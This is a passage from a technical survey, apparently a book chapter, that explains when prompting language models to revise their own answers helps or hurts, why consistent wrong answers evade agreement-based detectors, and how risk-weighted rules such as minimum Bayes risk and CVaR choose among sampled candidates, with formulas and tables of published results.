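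1. The first prompt asks for an answer.
2. The second shows the model its answer and asks for feedback that points to particular words or lines and proposes a change.
3. The third adds this feedback, along with all earlier answers and comments, and asks for a new answer.

The program repeats the last two steps up to four times, stopping early if the feedback signals that no more changes are needed. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow, with a suggestion to try the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version used.

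The loop worked well on tasks where an answer can be better or worse in many ways. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. On mathematics problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems, so it usually gave the model nothing to fix. Gains exceeded 5% when an outside source identified which answers were wrong.

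### Early failures on reasoning tasks

Some early studies reported large gains on reasoning tasks, but their programs used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran up to two rounds of revision with and without the answer key. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

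| Model and task | First answer | Revised without the key | Revised with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Two rounds of revision without the answer key lowered accuracy for all four models in the study on every task they attempted. When the program has the key, it never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall and even guessing can look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

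Huang and colleagues also found two problems with the baselines in earlier work. The first was that the baselines did not account for the number of responses each method used. A debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a plain vote among nine samples reached 88.2%. The second was that the first prompt could describe the task less fully than the feedback prompt did. This happened when Madaan and colleagues had the model write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and revision raised its score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

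### How accuracy changes from round to round

Let a be the current accuracy, k the chance that revision keeps a right answer right, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After another round, the right answers are those that the model kept plus those that it fixed:

a(new) = k × a + f × (1 − a)

At the limit a*, another round changes nothing, so a* = k a* + f(1 − a*). Solving for a* gives

a* = f / (1 − k + f)

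Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by k − f. After t rounds,

a(t) = a* + (k − f)^t × (a(0) − a*)

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and fixes 20% of its wrong answers in each round. The table compares two values of k.

| Right answers kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
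| 98% | 80% | 82.4% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 90.9% |

In the first round, the model in the top row fixes four answers in every hundred and spoils eight. The model in the bottom row also fixes four but spoils fewer than two. The first round breaks even at a keep rate of 95%. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that started at 95% would lose accuracy in both cases.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated k and f from one round of revision, in which the prompt only repeated the question. The predicted accuracy closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds.

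The formula treats k and f as constant across rounds, which may not hold on other tasks. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of fixing each error in one half of its errors and no chance of fixing any in the other half. In the first round f is 0.2, but it falls to 0.15 in the second because the remaining errors are harder on average. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. Open-ended answers improved early and then drifted, with harmful changes becoming more common, while models rarely changed their multiple-choice answers, right or wrong.

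### Similar repairs, different results

Later studies counted how many answers models kept and how many they fixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one round of intrinsic revision on 29 open-weight models. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

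Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had more positive results with newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Their tasks included SAT, where the model must find true or false values for variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives examples from both studies, with rates calculated from the published counts and percentages.

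| Study | Model | Task | Before | After | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 81% | 35% |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 95% | 35% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% |
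| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 97% | 25% |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one kept a larger share of its right answers. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost 1.1. The smaller model started with so many wrong answers that it fixed far more answers than it spoiled, even though it spoiled a fifth of its right ones.

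The effect of revision on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on the task. On SAT problems, Haiku changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. A SAT answer is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the clauses one at a time. Across the 23 tasks in BBEH, the average gain from revision tended to be larger on tasks where other models judged an answer easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). Scores rose 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell 4.3 points on film recommendations.

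When a model can't check an answer, asking it to revise may just lead it to give a different answer. In Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, Haiku changed its clue about 99% of the time and its score fell.

### Finding an error and fixing it

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake and correcting it. Li collected the wrong answers that three older models gave to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems.

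| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it detected, probably because it sometimes reached the right answer by solving the problem again. The hints gave the model's own guess about where the mistake was, so a wrong guess could mislead the correction. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed eight errors with them and five without.

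Li concludes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because the errors they still make are deeper. These data support that only weakly. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. The study also relied on the models to classify their own errors as shallow or deep.

The results from Stav and colleagues don't show a consistent pattern either. Gemini 3 Pro was their most accurate model on SAT and BBEH. It fixed every error on SAT, though there were only about seven. On BBEH, it fixed the smallest share of errors on open questions (9%) but the second-largest on multiple-choice questions (25%).

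Models sometimes fail to correct an error in their own text that they can correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models by placing the same mistake either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. Accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's own reply. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced this gap by 89.3%.

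Most of these errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Developers can still move an answer into a new message before asking for criticism, since this takes little effort. Both Li and Tsui started from wrong answers, so their figures measure f, not k. A prompt that makes a model more suspicious may raise f and lower k.

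### Why the studies disagree

The wording of the prompt affects this balance. In a separate test on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to change the answer led the models to correct more wrong answers, but the number of correct answers they made wrong rose by more.

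Format rules can also decide the result. When OLMo-3-7B was tested on GSM8K, the program kept the first answer unless the model's output contained an explicit request to change it. No request succeeded, so the model had 533 right answers both before and after revision.

The starting accuracy is a larger source of disagreement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on seven datasets. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.6% on GSM8K there before any correction, compared with 17.4% in Zhang's study. The studies' different question samples can't explain a gap of 64 points. Most of Zhang's 25.5-point gain must therefore be accuracy that a better first prompt or a longer answer would have recovered.

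CorrectBench reports gains for most methods, but the largest have a similar weakness. Averaged over its models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first prompt probably produced many unusable answers. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start gave 92.0%. The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, is better evidence because Self-Refine reached 81.8%, compared with 75.1% for the basic prompt and 72.6% for step-by-step reasoning. CorrectBench used only about 100 questions from each dataset.

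The first prompt also matters in Stav and colleagues' study. On BBEH's open questions, models were first told to give an exact short answer, then allowed to think step by step when revising, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. On HLE, a set of expert-level questions, models were told to reason both times. Gains ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 points and were significant for two of five models. The study didn't compare revision with a vote that used the same number of model calls.

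Models that already reason at length gain less from critique. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to puzzles, sorting, chess and competition mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o but fell for two reasoning models, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, where it kept only 55% of its correct answers.

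Rahmani and colleagues' own method, Self-Thought, has the model restate the task as a general template with its variables and constraints, then solve it again, without asking for criticism. This raised average accuracy by 3 to 24 points for all four models in their main comparison. Some of the rival methods' losses may reflect format failures. One rival method lowered o3-mini's accuracy on the number puzzle from 86.7% to exactly zero.

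Another approach is to train models to revise. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that reward successful corrections during training, often on tasks where a program can check the answer. Such training changes k and f themselves, while a better prompt only uses abilities the model already has.

### Revising only some answers

A program can also use signals from the first answer to decide whether to revise it. Zhang trained such gates on features like the model's confidence and whether its answer had a valid format. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the gate. On causal inference, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but did not improve with its gate.

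Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to build it. A developer should compare a gate with revising every answer and with revising none. Agents that act over many steps can similarly use low confidence to decide when to reconsider a step.

### Tests, search results and tool output

Outside information can raise both k and f. The program can keep an answer that passes a test, and a failed test can show the model which part to change. The application and guidelines may have helped the first section's underwriting agent in this way.

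Suppose a model keeps 90% of right answers and fixes 20% of wrong ones, the same rates that brought accuracy down to 67%. Its developers add a test that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the model revises only flagged answers. Out of 100 answers, 80 start out right. The test flags four of these, and revision makes 0.4 of them wrong on average. It also flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers, and revision fixes 3.2 of them. Accuracy rises to 82.8%. If the test is equally accurate on each new answer and the loop runs until every answer has passed, accuracy ends at about 89%. The remaining errors are wrong answers that passed the test, so more rounds can't remove them.

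CorrectBench compared versions of Reflexion, a method in which the model writes notes on its failed attempts and tries again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the basic prompt scored 80.8%, Reflexion without outside tools scored 69.5%, and Reflexion with tools scored 88.0%. On GSM8K, Reflexion lowered accuracy by 18.8 points without tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them.

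Tie and colleagues also measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of their harder datasets. CoVe, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which looks for evidence with a search tool, fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. By the formula above, CoVe would stop helping at an accuracy of about 84% and RARR at about 91%. The two methods differ in more than their use of search, so the difference in results may have other causes.

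Outside information can also mislead a model. CRITIC, a method that checks answers with tools, lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 9.0 points. Tie and colleagues analyzed failed corrections on GPQA and MATH and attributed 22.0% of them to outdated or incorrect evidence that the system had retrieved. A program that revises answers in response to search results therefore also needs a way to judge those results.

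## Wrong answers on which the samples agree

Suppose a model answers "Paris" in 49 of 50 samples when asked for the capital of France, and "Sydney" in 49 of 50 when asked for the capital of Australia. Agreement is 0.98 and entropy is 0.098 nats in both cases, but the second answer is wrong because the capital of Australia is Canberra.

Agreement and entropy depend only on the probabilities of the model's answers, not on which answer is correct. They measure how likely a new sample is to repeat an answer. This helps detect guesses, which tend to vary, but a model can repeat a misconception from its training data as consistently as a fact.

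### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every sample. They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, using the two-way implication test from semantic entropy, and counted all other errors as inconsistent. More samples or a higher temperature would move some errors from the consistent group to the inconsistent one. For example, if a model gives some other answer 5% of the time, all 15 samples still match with probability 0.46.

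Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. They suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as the cause, but did not test either explanation.

This pattern makes agreement between samples less useful as models improve. In the table's invented example of 100 questions, the larger model avoids most of the smaller model's inconsistent errors but none of its consistent ones.

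| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, samples agree | 60 | 75 |
| Right, samples differ | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, samples agree | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, samples differ | 20 | 5 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Error rate, all questions | 30% | 15% |
| Error rate, only when samples agree | 14% | 12% |

Abstaining when the samples differ halves the smaller model's error rate but lowers the larger model's by only three points.

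### How well other signals detect these errors

Tan and colleagues also tested several signals on each kind of error. They paired the right answers with either consistent errors or an equal number of inconsistent ones. One signal was a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. Hidden states are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes a text. A probe learns from answers that people or programs have already marked as right or wrong.

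The table gives AUROC, averaged here over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

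The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. A consistent error has an entropy of zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 except through chance differences between sets of samples.

P(True) doesn't depend on disagreement between samples, but it also does much worse on consistent errors. Probes do best, with a drop of 10 to 14 points.

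### An audit of GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often high agreement accompanies a wrong answer on difficult questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano.

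The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond. The last column gives the share of wrong majority answers among those with agreement of at least 0.8.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
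| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement, but its majority answers were no more accurate than mini's. These figures imply that about seven in ten of its errors had agreement of at least 0.8. Its majority answer was right 52% of the time at or above that level and about 35% of the time below it. The gap was much wider for mini without written reasoning, which was right 64% of the time at or above 0.8 and about 32% of the time below it.

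Under the payoffs used earlier (1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining), an agent that gave all of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would lose an average of 0.92 points per answer. Even with mini's answers from step-by-step reasoning, it would lose an average of 0.12.

Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond to 0.59 for mini on AIME. On AIME, GPT-4.1's agreement averaged only 0.46, and its majority answer was right 17% of the time.

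Ding also simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement to a larger model, GPT-4.1. The system's best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% from using mini for every question. GPT-4.1 was no better at the questions it was sent, which were the hardest, and its samples agreed more often.

The audit probably overstates the problem for a model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1 received only prompts that asked for a direct answer. In a paired comparison, asking mini for written reasoning cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. The runners also didn't record which version of each model they used, so Ding compared GPT-4.1 and mini again on 48 questions, using known versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) and the same accuracy.

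### Errors that recur and errors that depend on the prompt

Many of GPT-4.1's confident errors recurred across different people's prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who tried the question got agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples right. On 50%, at least one runner got this result. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the test, because Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

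Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, instead of the expected 25%. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of this false agreement into disagreement.

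In a smaller check, Ding sampled Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus had the highest agreement, reaching at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong (95% interval roughly 23% to 51%). The corresponding error rates were 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Haiku. Opus was right on 58% of all questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of about two questions, so the check doesn't establish that Sonnet is more accurate. These models reason internally even when a prompt asks for a direct answer, so reasoning evidently doesn't remove all consistent errors.

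### How much wrong agreement a fixed preference explains

A model can repeat a wrong answer simply because it assigns that answer the highest probability. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the GPT-4.1 data to estimate how much of the agreement among wrong answers this preference explains. They examined the runs (sets of 50 samples) whose most frequent answer was wrong.

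1. For each of these runs, they took the other runs on the same question and calculated how often the model was right and how it divided its wrong answers.
2. They simulated new runs by drawing independent samples with these probabilities, and kept those in which a wrong answer won.
3. They divided the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average in the real ones.

If, for example, average agreement is 0.72 in the simulated runs and 0.90 in the real ones, a fixed preference explains 80% of the agreement. The measured share was 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Simulations that spread the wrong answers evenly over the options explained only 34% to 55%, so the preference for particular wrong answers matters a lot.

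The rest of the agreement on AIME could come from differences between runs. Suppose three people's prompts lead the model to three different wrong answers, each in all 50 samples. Every run then has an agreement of 1, but the other two runs are evenly split between two answers, so simulating a run from them gives an agreement of only 0.56. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from run to run, the simulations produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement on AIME. Such variation is therefore large enough to explain the rest, but this simulation doesn't describe it accurately because it produces too much agreement.

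Zhang and colleagues then tested five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, using a single prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and four runs of 32 samples per question. A fixed preference explained all the agreement in each of the ten combinations of model and test, with ratios from 1.00 to 1.06. The excess over 1.00 comes from estimating each preference from only three other runs.

The data can't show whether GPT-4.1's errors have an extra source of agreement that the open models lack, because every GPT-4.1 run came from people who wrote their own prompts, while every open-model run came from one fixed procedure. The difference in procedure seems the more likely explanation. Independent samples from one prompt and one model are draws from the same distribution, so one would expect a ratio close to 1. Testing GPT-4.1 with a single prompt would help show whether the model or the procedure is responsible.

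A new prompt can reveal errors that more samples would not. For GPT-4.1 mini, the most frequent answer changed between paired runs on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. It changed on 17% of GPQA questions even when agreement was at least 0.98. But rewording a prompt won't expose the errors that recurred for every runner.

### Questions about common misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects about which people often hold false beliefs. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, drew five samples per question and found an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Average entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily.

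TruthfulQA is a hard case because its questions focus on popular misconceptions that models are likely to have learned from human-written text. Models therefore give the same wrong answer across samples far more often on TruthfulQA than on an ordinary set of questions.

Cho and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing P(True) with a simple probe on four sets of questions, using Qwen2-7B. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 and the probe 0.93. On the other three sets, which cover science, general claims and everyday knowledge, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the probe 0.91 to 0.97. The probe had a large advantage only on misconceptions.

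The size of that advantage is uncertain. Cho and colleagues tested the probes on right and wrong answers that people had written in advance, while semantic entropy depends on samples that the model generates. They did not test whether the probes work on answers that the models generate freely, as an agent would need.

### Reading a model's internal states

The results on TruthfulQA suggest that a model's hidden states can distinguish a misconception from a fact even when its output does not. Cho and colleagues extracted this distinction simply by averaging the hidden states of right answers and of wrong answers separately, then classifying each new answer by which average its hidden states were closer to. This worked about as well as a trained classifier. With 100 labelled answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen2-7B.

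They also changed the hidden states during generation. Moving the states towards the average for right answers lowered Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and moving them the other way raised it to 61%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The signal therefore has some influence on what the model writes.

However, a probe that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three other sets. On HaluEval, whose items have a different structure, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so an agent relying on them would have tended to trust wrong answers more than right ones. Training on several sets raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters, but hardly raised it for the very small GPT-2 models.

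A high score may also reflect something other than whether the answer is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output tracked the answer the model kept. Such a probe would partly measure the model's commitment to an answer, which is also high for a consistent error. Length is another possible confounder. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) examines detectors that use patterns in a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Controlling for length lowered the detectors' AUROC by up to 0.28. The remaining signal pointed in opposite directions on two sets of questions, so a detector would have to be set up separately for each.

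### Using logits instead of probabilities

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give three tokens the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Ma and colleagues argue that the level is also informative, since earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data.

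After grouping the samples as semantic entropy does, the method computes

U = −(1/N) Σ z̄(s)

where N is the number of samples, z̄(s) is the average logit of the tokens in sample s, and the sum runs over the samples in one group. A lower U means more confidence. When all the samples agree, U is simply minus the average logit, so it can differ between two questions that both have zero entropy.

Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers are wrong when all the samples have the same meaning. They tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a set of factual questions in Chinese, and Semantic Energy's AUROC was 2.8 to 5.9 points higher than semantic entropy's. On questions where all the samples had the same meaning, semantic entropy gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC was 0.5. Semantic Energy's was between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better but still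 a weak signal.

Semantic Energy was compared only with semantic entropy, which is easy to beat when every entropy is zero. In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.66 on consistent errors. Those tests used other models and questions, but the result suggests that Semantic Energy may not add much to asking the model directly to assess its answer.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training objective does not directly determine the level of the logits. A threshold chosen for one model is unlikely to suit another. The method also needs the raw logits, which users of most commercial models can't obtain.

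### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors.

A cross-model probe uses the hidden states of a second model, the verifier, as it processes the question and the first model's answer. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from this probe and from a probe on the first model. On consistent errors, adding the verifier's probe raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and testing used the same set of questions, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they used different sets. The method takes less compute than drawing a new set of samples from a second model because the verifier processes the answer only once.

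The size of the verifier seems to matter more than its origin. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the SciQ questions, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on a larger verifier alone reached 0.874 with Llama3.1-70B and 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B, while probes on two 3-billion-parameter verifiers reached about 0.81. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a model with more knowledge.

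A probe on the verifier doesn't need the first model's hidden states, so a developer could use an open model to check a commercial model's answers. The tests don't show whether this works when the commercial model is much stronger than the verifier.

The results from GPT-4.1 and Claude give less reason to think that models' errors are independent. Ding compared the two models' majority answers on 46 GPQA questions. The expected share in the table is the rate at which two models would choose the same wrong option by chance, given how often each chose each option when wrong.

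| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Observed share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Each model's samples usually agreed on these shared errors, so the two models weren't both guessing. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, though faults in the questions may explain some of these. Zhang and colleagues cite a much larger study by Kim and colleagues, covering more than 350 models, in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Sánchez also found that failures overlapped between different companies' models.

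These percentages are not directly comparable with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, which covers all of one model's consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. Ding and Kim and colleagues counted only questions both models got wrong. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was overall, Opus repeated roughly a quarter of GPT-4.1's errors and the other two Claude models about 40%.

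The effect on an agent can be large. Take 100 high-agreement answers by GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 52 right and 48 wrong. Suppose the agent gives an answer only if a second model agrees, and the second model confirms 75% of the right answers.

| Wrong answers that the second model repeats | Answers given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 89% |
| 25% | 51 | 76% |
| 40% | 58 | 67% |

With the earlier payoffs, answering is worthwhile above 75% accuracy. With the second model, these answers are clearly worth giving in the first case and barely worth giving in the second, but the agent should still abstain in the third. To find out which case applies, a developer has to test the two models together on questions with known answers.

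## Choosing among candidates when bad outcomes matter more

Mistakes rarely do equal harm, but a vote returns the most frequent answer regardless of how harmful it would be if wrong. For example, an agent that handles insurance claims loses more by paying a false one than by asking for an extra document. An agent with rough estimates of the harm from each mistake can use them to choose among its candidates.

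### The best average against the samples

The standard approach in decision theory is to maximise expected utility. The agent multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. Minimum Bayes risk applies this to sampled text by treating each sample as a possible right answer. The value of a candidate c is

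value(c) = (1/N) Σ G(c, s)

where the sum runs over the N samples s, and G(c, s) is the gain from returning c if s is right. "Risk" here means average loss, so the candidate with the lowest risk has the highest average gain.

If G is 1 when a sample matches c and 0 otherwise, the sum counts the matching samples, and the rule returns the most frequent answer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *It's MBR All the Way Down* to show that self-consistency is a special case of minimum Bayes risk. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the consensus results of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the same way.

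With these gains, the values in the ten-sample example are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Suppose instead that returning A when B is right has a gain of −5, while every other mistake still has a gain of 0. The value of A falls to 0.6 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.9, and B becomes the best choice even though it has half as many votes as A.

The gain can also depend on how far apart two answers are. The five repair estimates from earlier were 100, 102, 98, 101 and 400. If the loss is the distance from the right figure, the best choice is the median, 101. If each dollar of underestimate costs ten times as much as a dollar of overestimate, the best choice is 400, even though it looks like an outlier, because ignoring it would be so expensive if it were right. Its average loss is 240, compared with 597 for the next best choice, 102.

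For longer texts, G usually measures similarity, and the rule picks the sample most like the others on average. Any faults in the measure therefore affect the choice. Bertsch and colleagues cite studies in which one common translation measure, BLEU, led to shorter sentences, and another, COMET, led to more mistakes in names and numbers. When samples are few, they also recommend using a broad set to represent the possible right answers and a separate, smaller set of good texts as the candidates.

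All these calculations use the model's own probabilities, so if all ten samples give the same wrong answer, minimum Bayes risk returns that answer whatever loss function is used.

### Rules that give more weight to bad outcomes

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Action 2 always gives a reward of 3. The mean reward for action 1 is 9 − 5 = 4. Its variance is 0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 54² = 324, so its standard deviation is 18. The table applies several rules to this choice.

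| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | Action 1 |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | −5 | 3 | Action 2 |
| Worst possible outcome | −50 | 3 | Action 2 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −50 | 3 | Action 2 |
| CVaR, worst half | −2 | 3 | Action 2 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.01 | 2.1 | 3 | Action 2 |
| Lower confidence bound, 100 past results | 1.0 | 3 | Action 2 |
| Lower confidence bound, 1,000 past results | 3.1 | 3 | Action 1 |

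The mean-deviation rule subtracts k standard deviations from the mean. Action 1 scores 4 − 18k and action 2 scores 3, so the rule selects action 2 when k is above 1/18 (about 0.056).

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases. For action 1, the worst tenth contains only the −50. The worst half contains the −50 with weight 0.1 and the 10 with weight 0.4, so its average is (−5 + 4)/0.5 = −2. In general the CVaR of action 1 is 10 − 6/α for any α of at least 0.1, and it exceeds 3 only when α is above 0.86. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

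CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

where Z is the outcome and η is a threshold. With α = 0.2 and η = 10, the expected shortfall below the threshold is 0.1 × 60 = 6, and the formula gives 10 − 6/0.2 = −20.

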